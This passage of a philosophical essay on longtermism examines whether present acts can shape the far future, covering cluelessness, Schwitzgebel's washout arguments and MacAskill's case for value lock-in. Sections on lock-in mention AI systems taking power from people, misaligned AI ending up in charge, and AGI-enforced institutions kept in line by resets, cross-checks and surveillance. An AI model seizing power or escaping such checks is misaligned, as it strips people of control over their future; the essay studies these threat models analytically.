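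This view rules out lock-in. If small accidents can turn a republic into a dictatorship at any time, they can also turn the dictatorship back. A world that sensitive never enters an attractor it cannot leave. The share of variance settled stays near zero until a few centuries before whatever date we care about, as it does for the value of $x$ at step 100 of the logistic map. If history is instead sensitive now but will later settle down, the last sensitive period would be special.

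### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves agrees with Lenman that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another once we count all the consequences for all time. But people who choose under uncertainty can go by expected value, which weights each possible result by its probability. She argues that unforeseeable effects usually make no difference to expected value.

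Take the old lady again. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. For any story of how that could happen, there is an exact counterpart, just as plausible, in which walking past her produces the dictator. Let $V_1$ be the value of the future with the dictator and $V_2$ the value of the future without, and give each story the same probability $p$. Together they contribute

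$$p\,(V_1 - V_2) + p\,(V_2 - V_1) = 0$$

to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. If every unforeseeable effect comes in such pairs, only the foreseeable ones remain, and helping is better because it gets the old lady across the road. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable even if it is extremely unlikely, provided the act changes its probability in a definite direction. She calls cases with this symmetry simple cluelessness.

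The two probabilities must be almost exactly equal for this to work. If a trillion lives depended on the choice, and you were 50.1 per cent confident that helping was better for them, the expected gain from helping would be 0.2 per cent of a trillion, or two billion lives, which would far outweigh the old lady's safety.

Lenman objected that the only justification for the exact equality is the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no evidence favouring any of them. This principle can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if you divide them into ten colours including red, it is a tenth. Greaves replies that this defeats only the unrestricted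 principle. Doctors start from some version of the principle when they draw conclusions from a medical trial, and few of us would reject their conclusions for that reason. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions, but thinks equal probabilities are plainly correct in the case of the old lady.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks even this concedes too much. His forum post *Consequentialism and cluelessness* argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that our ignorance of the distant future gives us no reason to weigh against that value. The MIT handout similarly argues that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

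This seems right as advice on whether to help an old lady cross the road, but it is consistent with Lenman's account of history. Whether there is a dictator in the twenty-second century may really depend on whether someone stopped at the kerb to help her. Greaves shows only that this dependence gives nobody a reason to stop or to walk on.

### Reasons on both sides

Many important choices lack this symmetry. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

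Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save and what those lives are worth. But each saved child also adds a person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may go on to have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families choose to have. It is hard to know whether a larger population is good or bad for everyone else, and that effect could outweigh the benefit to the children themselves. Greaves also cites a worry that governments feel less pressure to provide health care when outsiders pay for clinics.

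The case that the world has too many people relies on different facts from the case that it has too few, so having arguments on both sides doesn't make them equally likely to be right. A foundation that wants to shape the rules for a new technology faces the same problem, because strict rules might prevent accidents or might hand control to a few large firms.

Greaves tentatively suggests that a reasonable person in such a case has a range of sets of probabilities rather than a single one, with some favouring the donation and some opposing it. Whether the person may donate then depends on the rule for choosing. One rule permits any act unless every set of probabilities ranks some alternative higher, so it permits both giving and not giving. A stricter rule forbids any act that even one set ranks below an alternative, so it forbids both. On the rule Greaves finds most promising, there is no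 fact about which act is permissible. Greaves is unsure how much this matters, since the same problem arises when people choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage to decide.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, fewer acts than she thinks have effects that cancel out. But research can help most in complex cases. Economists can study how child mortality affects family size, for example, while nobody can find out how a disturbance of the air will affect the next millennium.

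### Schwitzgebel's three arguments

Longtermists often reason that even a tiny chance of affecting trillions of future people is worth a great deal. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, replied to this reasoning in a 2022 blog post, *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, which he later developed into a paper of the same name. In the paper, Schwitzgebel (2023) claims that we are never justified in believing that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence more than a billion years ahead. His three arguments, which he calls infinite washout, cluelessness and negligibility, all remain in the version for the journal *Utilitas*.

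**Infinite washout.** Schwitzgebel thinks the simplest reading of current physics is that the universe lasts forever and that chance fluctuations of any size eventually occur, including ones that create new galaxies. If you raise your hand, you disturb particles that disturb other particles without end. Eventually one of them reaches an astronomer's instrument in a future galaxy and changes her career, and another gives a diplomat cancer, which leads to a war. On this view, nearly every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

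Now compare giving a million dollars to an effective charity, with ordinary benefit $m$, with spending it on burning down the house of a neighbour who has an annoying dog. If you are 99.9 per cent sure that this cosmology is false, the expected value of the gift is

$$0.999\,m + 0.001\,(\infty - \infty)$$

which is undefined, and so is the expected value of the arson. Any probability above zero has the same result. Schwitzgebel concludes that standard decision theory breaks down unless it gives less weight to later effects.

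The mathematics is correct, but the argument does not count specially against planning for the far future, because it also makes the gift and the arson incomparable for someone who cares mainly about the next decade. Everyone therefore needs a way to repair the comparison, and Greaves's pairing of stories looks like a natural one. If the effects in distant galaxies are equally likely to go either way, we might compare the acts only on what remains. Schwitzgebel objects that removing a finite amount from an infinite sum leaves it infinite, and that existing repairs cover only limited cases. But he accepts that a longtermist could reasonably ignore everything after the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. The question about human civilisation concerns thousands or millions of years, so the argument hardly affects it.

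**Cluelessness.** Schwitzgebel asks why ignorance would justify a cutoff at heat death but not an earlier one. He argues that we can easily invent stories in which an act improves the next billion years, and just as easily invent ones in which a terrible act does, but that we have no good way to evaluate either kind. He gives two examples of the second kind.

In the first, humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years. Let a year with humans and other thriving species, such as dolphins, be worth $X$, a year with the other species alone $X/100$, and a year after a human-made catastrophe $X/200$. Over a billion years, carrying on then gives a total of about $5 \times 10^6 X$, while dying out peacefully now gives $10^7 X$. But carrying on is better if humanity has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting the whole billion years. Schwitzgebel anticipates this and answers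 that a gentler intelligent species might evolve in our absence. The comparison then depends on whether our own chance of lasting exceeds that species' chance by more than about half a percentage point, which nobody knows.

The other story is an argument for nuclear war. Suppose a war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but if anyone survives, fear makes them more cautious and the risk of extinction falls from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century. The overall chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. This result is also sensitive to the numbers, since the advantage disappears if the war has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or if the survivors remember the lesson for less than about 5,000 years.

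Schwitzgebel wants to show how easy it is to produce such stories, not to recommend extinction or war, and their fragility doesn't weaken his point. But the calculations suggest that we can sometimes tell a better story from a worse one. A story that needs a lesson to last fifty centuries assumes a lot, particularly if the person telling it doubts that present acts have lasting effects.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion also has to be very strong because, as he sees, 50.1 per cent confidence in a good outcome would be enough for the longtermist when trillions of lives are at stake. He therefore holds that we should either balance the probabilities exactly or stop using decision theory for such distant effects. Exact balance is easy to defend in the case of the old lady, but it is hard to defend here because the reasons on each side differ. Schwitzgebel himself accepts Greaves's reply to Lenman for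 finite cases and suggests that his own stories may be examples of complex cluelessness.

**Negligibility.** Schwitzgebel argues that even if we knew which acts were good for the long run, their expected effect would be tiny, because an effect must survive every intervening period and the chances of survival multiply. How quickly they shrink depends on the disruption rate, the chance per period that something cancels or reverses the effect. The table gives the chance that an effect persists at three constant rates. Schwitzgebel uses the highest and the lowest in his paper, and the middle one matches an extinction risk he suggested in an earlier blog post.

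| Disruption rate | After 1,000 years | After a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% per century | 0.1% | about $10^{-3{,}010}$ | about $10^{-3{,}010{,}300}$ |
| 1% per century | 90% | about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | about $10^{-43{,}600}$ |
| 1% per million years | 99.999% | 99% | 0.004% |

Large stakes don't automatically make up for small chances. If an act has one chance in a trillion of adding a trillion good lives, one in ten trillion of adding ten trillion, and so on, each possibility adds one life to the expected total. With a cap of $10^{50}$ lives, the total is 39. If the series instead starts at one chance in ten quadrillion of adding a trillion lives, and each tenfold rise in the number of lives makes the chance twenty times smaller, the total is only 0.0002 of a life, even with no cap. Schwitzgebel thinks the smaller chances are more realistic. A voter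 in an election with ten million voters has roughly one chance in ten million of deciding it, and he finds it implausible that a donation's chance of adding a trillion lives after a billion years is only a hundred thousand times smaller than that.

Much depends on the disruption rate staying constant, though Schwitzgebel does consider a case in which it falls. He grants a 1 per cent chance that people who survive the next 10,000 years will nearly eliminate the risk of extinction and lock in good values, with a disruption rate of 1 per cent per million years from then on. Under these assumptions, the chance of a lasting effect is about one in 2.3 million. For an act to have one chance in a trillion of making the intended difference, it would need about one chance in 430,000 of making it during the first 10,000 years. That is implausible for a donation of $100,000, but much less so for a decision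 by a powerful government.

Uncertainty about the rate matters even more. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that we could reasonably give a 5 or 10 per cent probability to something ensuring humanity's long-term survival, such as settlement in space or a benign world authority. Suppose you think there is a 95 per cent chance that the disruption rate is 50 per cent per century forever, and a 5 per cent chance that it soon falls to zero. In the first case, the chance of avoiding disruption shrinks towards zero, but your overall estimate of that chance never falls much below 5 per cent, even after a billion years. This weakens the argument considerably but doesn't refute it. A longtermist still needs an act that changes the odds of reaching the safe state, since humanity could survive without a particular donation having helped.

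### Washed out but not small

When Schwitzgebel says that an act's effects wash out, he is making a claim about expectations. He allows that such an act may still have random good and bad effects, and in his first argument he assumes that it has infinitely many. His definition is broader than most because it covers both effects that shrink and effects whose direction we cannot know. So an act can have no expected influence on the year one billion and still be the reason one civilisation exists then rather than another.

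His position is also narrower than "nothing we do now matters." He thinks a nuclear war would probably be bad over a thousand years, and he supports work on climate change and the risks of AI for its effects over several centuries. He argues that unpredictable effects overwhelm the predictable ones somewhere between a thousand and a billion years out, though he doesn't say where. To show how hard it is to see even a thousand years ahead, he asks us to imagine a medieval scholar trying to predict what the Song dynasty's reunification of China would lead to a thousand years later.

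### Chappell's reply

Chappell's *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (January 2022) replies to an earlier post by Schwitzgebel, "Against Longtermism". It predates both the August post and the paper, so it doesn't address infinite washout. Two of the objections Chappell answers bear on whether anyone can steer the far future.

The earlier post argued that humanity cannot survive for a million years with a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century. Chappell replied that the risk might not stay that high. People might spread to other star systems, so that no single disaster could reach them all, or an enormously powerful, friendly AI might stop them from doing serious harm. In the comments, Schwitzgebel allowed that it might be reasonable to assume about a 1 per cent chance of long-term survival, and that the stakes could still be enormous after dividing by 100. He later wavered about this concession.

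They disagreed more deeply about ignorance. Chappell doubted that survivors would learn anything lasting from a nuclear war, given how little people were spending on preventing pandemics after two years of one. He also argued that we should by default expect wealth, knowledge and good institutions to help, because they increase what humanity can do, and greater abilities generally help people solve whatever problems they meet. He thought any story in which they backfire needs a special explanation. Schwitzgebel replied that greater abilities include greater power to destroy ourselves, which is plausibly why the risk of extinction is higher in the twenty-first century than in the seventeenth. Chappell granted that particular technologies bring new dangers, but saw no reason to think that global health and development in general do more harm than good.

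Chappell has the easier task, since even a slight reason to favor either direction is enough to refute Schwitzgebel's claim of total ignorance. But growth in human abilities is a good example of complex cluelessness, and calling one side the default doesn't settle how to weigh the other. Chappell's case is more convincing for acts whose dangers we can examine one by one.

Chappell also argued that even a remote chance of finding a reliable way to improve the far future makes it very important to look for one. Schwitzgebel partly answers this in his paper, where he argues that thinking about such distant effects takes effort and invites overconfidence, and that even expert political and economic forecasters do little better than chance beyond five to ten years. If so, decisions based on billion-year forecasts are more likely to be mistakes than insights. In *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to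 Longtermism* (2024), written after he presented his arguments to longtermists at Oxford, he still held that expectations about a future that distant should not influence our thinking at all. His point about forecasters is a good reason to distrust particular predictions, but a weaker reason not to study what makes effects last, because history contains evidence about that.

### Telling this view apart from dissipation

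If Lenman is right, societies that start out almost alike should often end up with different kinds of government, religion and economy, for reasons too small for historians to find. Moore would expect them to stay alike. If separate societies in similar circumstances kept developing the same broad arrangements, that would be strong evidence against the inference that different people would create different kinds of society, even if the people would certainly differ.

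Lenman's view is much harder to separate from Shiller's. Both expect reruns of history from slightly different starts to reach different outcomes. We could tell the views apart only by repeating exactly the same start, which nobody can do with a civilisation. The repeated runs would be identical in the deterministic world that Lenman mostly has in mind, but would diverge if there were genuine chance. In the railway lottery, both would expect the winning and losing towns to have much the same range of fortunes after enough centuries. Shiller allows for exceptions if the stations caused something irreversible, but there can't be any if sensitivity really is constant.

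They also disagree about how much knowledge could help. If Shiller is right, there is almost nothing to discover about which future a routine act favours. On Lenman's view, each act pushes history one way or the other, and a perfect observer could tell which. But when the consequences double with every generation, halving our ignorance lets us see only about one generation further.

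## The view that one short period settles the long run

Influencing the far future would be much easier if the world were about to settle into a lasting condition. It would be enough to affect which condition that was, without tracing an act's consequences through hundreds of generations. Greaves and MacAskill give this answer to the washing-out objection in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They accept that the expected difference between two acts often shrinks with time, and for some decisions so fast that the near-term effects matter most. But they deny that this is true of every choice now open to society.

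### Choosing between persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill picture a space in which each point is one complete arrangement of the world at a single moment, and history is a path through that space. A persistent state is a region where the path, once it enters, stays for an extremely long time on average. The world can still change a lot within that region. One such region contains every arrangement in which human beings exist, and another contains all the rest.

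Suppose two persistent states are within reach, the better one is worth $v$ more per century, and the world will stay in whichever one it enters for $T$ centuries on average. An act that raises the chance of the better state by $\Delta p$ then has an expected benefit of about

$$\Delta p \times v \times T$$

Even a tiny $\Delta p$ is valuable if $T$ is large enough, so much of the dispute is about $T$. Schwitzgebel's highest disruption rate, 50 per cent per century, gives a $T$ of only two centuries, while his lowest, 1 per cent per million years, gives a million centuries.

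Extinction is the standard example of an event that would settle the long run. If 100 trillion people would otherwise live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. But such a reduction may be expensive. Finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide would cost up to $1.2 billion, and the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that spending $100 on the search would add 0.00003 lives if 100 trillion people are still to come. Spending $100 on bednets saves 0.025 lives, so the search is the better choice only if the future population is much larger than 100 trillion.

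Their figures for AI look better but rest on judgement. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and they guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. On those numbers, spending $100 would do about as much good as saving 100 lives, even on the smaller estimate of the future's size. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for such estimates.

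With AI, the argument also applies to outcomes other than extinction. An AI system could take power from people, or an authoritarian ruler could use AI to dominate the world and then hand control to a system with the ruler's own goals. Either future could contain an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts, so these lasting states could differ mainly in how well lives go.

### Why history might stop changing

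MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. The review *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists the claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious premises. The comparison gives no reason to think that society will become rigid, but MacAskill tries to give one in his later Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence.

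MacAskill argues that people have so far had little control over the distant future because they die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. New technologies, natural disasters, mistakes, rebellions and foreign powers also upset the arrangements they leave behind. He thinks AGI could speed up research enough to give society the means to remove these sources of change within years or decades.

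| Development | Source of change it would remove |
|---|---|
| AGI-enforced institutions | Officials who reinterpret or abandon the founders' goals |
| Immortality, digital or biological | The death of rulers and the turnover of generations |
| Designed beings | Children who grow up with different values from their parents |
| Strong self-modification | People who change their minds |
| Technological maturity, when nothing major is left to invent | Inventions that shift the balance of power |
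| Global concentration of power | Competition between states, firms and ideologies |
| Lasting defence-dominance | Conquest |

MacAskill illustrates immortality by imagining that Stalin uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The evidence that a ruler's death matters so much is mixed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that an end to ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, so immortality might do little without some of the other developments.

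A ruler who could design citizens to approve of the regime would not need secret police. The same technology could make a society's values permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designs new beings to share its present morality could end that progress without meaning to. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, or adopt both a desire to obey a particular teacher and a desire never to lose that desire.

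A world dictator might later give up power or reconsider, so concentrated power would not completely settle the long-term future. MacAskill thinks both are unlikely, because a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments. He also expects people who seize such power to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic than average.

Even with several competing powers, the division of the world could become permanent without anyone intending it if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but star systems might be so hard to invade that their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Power would then stay with the groups that were strongest when settlement began if star systems went to whoever reached them first, or with the richest groups if governments auctioned them. MacAskill thinks this could happen soon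 after AGI, since a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from something other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from people. More than a sixth of today's variance would then be resolved this century by matters such as which people hold power and which values they entrench.

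In a civilisation that lasts a million years, an equal share for each century would be 0.01 per cent, so MacAskill expects this century to settle more than 3,000 times its equal share. But two-thirds of the variance would still be unsettled when the century ends, so his claim is weaker than the view that one short period settles everything. Later centuries could still matter more in total.

He presents the figure as his own judgement. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth, during which a small lead for one country or alliance could become decisive. Cheap biological weapons and persuasive new ideologies would give leaders reason to build surveillance systems and secure their position for a while, and they could use that time to secure it for longer.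 If they could also live indefinitely, self-interest alone would motivate them to stay in power.

MacAskill adds that rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs, from Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. This is good evidence that some people would attempt lock-in, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. In a short summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he is "not very confident" that the events he describes will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to make steering them very valuable.

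### Why extinction may be less special

Many people who believe that most effects wash out make an exception for extinction. They conclude that we should help humanity survive but cannot predictably improve the future it goes on to have. MacAskill replies that extinction would mainly change who occupies our part of the universe. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at about 50 per cent. Taking one half for both, the chance that the region stays empty is

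$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If a replacement civilisation would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what it would be worth if nobody could replace us. To think it is worth more, you have to believe human civilisation would be better than the alternatives. The same goes for preventing an AI takeover, since the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make these comparisons has no strong reason not to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

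The point about consistency is a good one, but people could become consistent in two ways. They could start comparing human futures with each other, or they could become less sure that extinction and takeover are bad in the long run. The second would bring back complex cluelessness, this time about effects that everyone agrees would last.

### How AGI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill takes his most detailed mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues. Suppose a world government, or a single dominant country, wants its constitution to last indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that religions and political institutions can survive for centuries partly because people can copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined. *AGI and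 Lock-in* therefore proposes storing a mind that can answer new questions, which could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AGI that has discussed a wide range of difficult cases with the founders.

Storing the mind exactly is mostly an engineering problem. Suppose each copy of a digit in its code has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year, independently of the others, and a machine resets every copy to the majority value once a year. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in any year is about 0.03 per cent. With eleven, it is about 4 in 10 billion, and each further pair of copies cuts that chance by a factor of nearly 30. A fire could corrupt all the copies in one building at once, so the government would have to keep them far apart.

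An AGI that governs must learn about a changing world, and what it learns may change its goals, so an exact copy is not enough. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. To decide a difficult case, the government would start several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders, and have them discuss the answer. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The government would often reset systems that did routine work to an earlier, tested state, and other systems would check their decisions. If some argument kept changing the judges' goals, the government could keep it away from them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

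The government would also have to survive its opponents. AI systems would run the army, the police and the energy supply, so people could not threaten it by going on strike or refusing orders. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost around $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At lower future prices, a rich government could have an AI system watch each person. They think the government would probably need much less surveillance, perhaps only enough to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

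None of this requires superhuman AI. A government without rivals could also use slow and expensive methods to check its systems. But it would need AI systems that reliably pursue the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to build those. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if this problem remains unsolved, misaligned AI systems will end up in charge, rather than ordinary human politics returning.

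### What could still undo it

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly examines whether such an institution is feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they could not later change. People, or AI systems, might also reach similar moral conclusions from very different starting points if they thought for long enough. In that case, an early choice of values would last only if the institution refused to reconsider it.

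Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation. To last for billions of years, it would have to settle in space, where it might meet aliens with stronger armies. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, although usable resources would eventually run out.

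The case is weakest on changes in the AI systems' values. The writers know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they concede that they cannot "identify and exclude all possible sources of drift." They are also unsure about computer security, since one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Even a small chance of lock-in each century makes it likely eventually, if that chance persists. If the world has a 1 per cent chance each century of entering a state it never leaves, the chance that it has not entered one is 37 per cent after 10,000 years and 0.004 per cent after 100,000. This assumes that permanent states exist, and it is no reason to think that the world will enter one this century.

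### Whether any power could hold its values steady

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living forever would make anyone's values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book, he observes that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and individual people change their values too. Software also has no fixed lifespan, but its values often change, and it "consistently rots." He also argues that immortality does not lead to domination, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing.

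Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he concedes that his own treatment of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy." He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman.

That longer work answers much of what Hanson says about values. Firms and nations change partly because they depend on successive people with their own goals. Stored software doesn't decay by itself, but it stops working properly when the systems around it change. A government that could restart its original judges and slow down change around them would avoid much of both problems. Hanson also doubts that designers could keep an AGI's values separate from the rest of its thinking, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that designers might fail to do so. Their system of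 resets and cross-checks is meant to work even then, but nobody has tested it for even a decade.

Hanson's objection about power is harder to answer. Someone has to take control of the world before they can impose stable values on it. He thinks MacAskill's book relies on "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he considers this unlikely. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution. MacAskill's later essay describes routes to lock-in that don't require one, such as strong defences that preserve a balance of power, or a treaty that AGI enforces. Two countries could make such a treaty binding if each could verify that all the other's military and police AI systems would obey it. But MacAskill still expects one country or alliance to become dominant, an expectation that depends on a small lead growing very fast.

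Hanson also predicts that any power on Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, but this hardly matters to a dispute about the next million years. His warning about MacAskill's remedies matters more. In his book, MacAskill favours a "long reflection", perhaps centuries of safe debate before humanity does anything irreversible, along with limits on competition between countries. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce both could itself lock in the world's values. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which preventing a worse lock-in requires locking in some institutions first, but Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger.

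Lock-in might also begin without a takeover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments in which urgent, emotional issues crowd out slower and larger ones, until the experts who could forecast those slower risks leave. Meanwhile, AI systems that allocate resources keep applying the values people gave them at one moment in history, even as moral understanding improves. Values chosen in 2026 would last only if something stopped people from retraining or replacing the systems, and developers now replace their leading models every few months. The paper describes a plausible way for values to become entrenched for a while, but making them permanent would take something like MacAskill's mechanisms.

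### The odds of living at the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill once argued that this is probably false. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) measures how influential a time is by the expected good someone could do then by spending a given sum directly, rather than investing it. He tests the hypothesis that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

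His first argument starts from the idea that, before looking at the evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from all these people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

$$\frac{10^6}{10^{24}} = 10^{-18}$$

Even if only 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior probability is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, you would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the hypothesis were true as if it were false. MacAskill says that this ratio is about 3 for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, and that statisticians regard a ratio of 100 as decisive.

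MacAskill also calls the hypothesis "fishy". If our reasoning leads us to conclude that we live at the most important time in history, we should suspect the reasoning, just as we should suspect that nobody shuffled a pack of cards that is dealt in perfect order. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than the importance of other times. MacAskill's example is the ancient Chinese philosopher Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify the country because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

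A similar argument applies to MacAskill's own later estimate. At most three centuries can each account for a third or more of the variance, because the shares cannot add up to more than one. In a civilisation with 10,000 centuries ahead of it, a century picked at random has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of being one of them.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis takes humanity's survival for granted. Parfit thought our time decisive largely because humanity might not survive it. Let $N$ be the number of people still to come, in millions. When $N$ is uncertain, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of $1/N$ over the possible futures, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of $N$. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, this average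 is at least

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is about 1 in 77,000, or 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure for a trillion trillion people. Evidence that multiplies the odds by about 8,600 would then be enough to raise the probability to 1 in 10.

Mogensen is right about the average, but nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. People alive now rank highly in those futures partly because so few others ever live. The correction therefore supports Parfit's case, which depends on extinction, much more than it supports the case for lock-in, in which a short period determines the course of a long and populous future. If we assume that humanity will have such a future, MacAskill's low prior is unchanged.

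A better reply from defenders of lock-in is that we already know we are not at a random point in history. We live unusually early, on a single planet, during exceptionally fast economic and technological growth. MacAskill answers that these facts favour any of the next few centuries about as much as this one. Even so, if we concluded from them that the decisive century was one of the next ten, this century would start with a chance of about 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 10,000. In 2020 MacAskill described the evidence for lock-in as informal argument. Researchers have since measured rapid growth in AI abilities, but those measurements are better evidence of when AGI might arrive than of whether anyone could then keep values stable.

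MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown along with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of almost no way to protect humanity from extinction, and accepted slavery. He thinks this person should have saved money for us to spend, and that we should expect later generations to be wiser than we are. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

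Mogensen replies that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent making more people altruistic as investment, yet he allows that people in 1600 may have had great direct influence by shaping values through religious institutions. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, longtermists would always be investing. The unclear line matters for lock-in because someone who founds a lasting institution is arguably both spending and investing.

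The 2020 paper and the 2025 essay are partly compatible. MacAskill notes that a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all later history without knowing it would have lived at a pivotal time, but not an influential one. Similarly, this century could settle a third of the variance while the people alive understand too little to push the outcome in a good direction.

### Prediction and correction in a chaotic world

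A ruler with perfectly stable values could still fail to get the intended future if events were too hard to predict. AI Impacts argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. For example, a superhuman AI could not plan a pinball shot more than a few bounces ahead, or take over the world by making one person speak in a slightly different tone and relying on the chain of events that followed. This weakens MacAskill's suggestion that advanced AI would forecast well enough to save rulers from most mistakes.

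But staying in power depends less on long forecasts than on correcting problems as they arise. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, as long as they adjust their actions daily. City planners also try to keep traffic flowing smoothly so that it doesn't become chaotic.

The logistic map shows why frequent correction works. The value 3/4 maps to itself, but a small distance from 3/4 roughly doubles with each step. Suppose someone wants to keep the value near 3/4 and can measure it only to within 0.001. Without correction, an error of that size makes the value unpredictable after about ten steps. If the person instead moves the measured value back to 3/4 at every step, an error of at most 0.001 remains, and it grows to about 0.002 before the next correction. Adjustments of about 0.003 or less therefore keep the value close to 3/4 for as long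 as they continue. With corrections every five steps, the value can stray by about 0.03, and with corrections every ten steps, it can end up almost anywhere.

A government could keep a society close to a chosen condition without being able to predict the next thousand years. It would have to notice departures early, have enough power to reverse them, and keep doing both indefinitely. An early decision could last in this way if it created an institution that kept correcting departures from what was decided. Without such an institution, the decision's effects would be much harder to sustain.

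Hanson's doubts about stable values also apply here, because an institution whose goals drift will steer society towards different outcomes over time. AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's behaviour within about a second. If so, a founder's uploaded mind might answer a particular question differently from the founder but might still have the same broad values, just as two diverging logistic sequences have the same long-run average.

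### What would count for or against the view

If this view is right, the share of variance settled should jump around the arrival of AGI. Before then, most effects should fade, because death, new technology and foreign rivals have had plenty of time to disrupt them. We should therefore expect evidence that past effects faded whether this view or dissipation is right.

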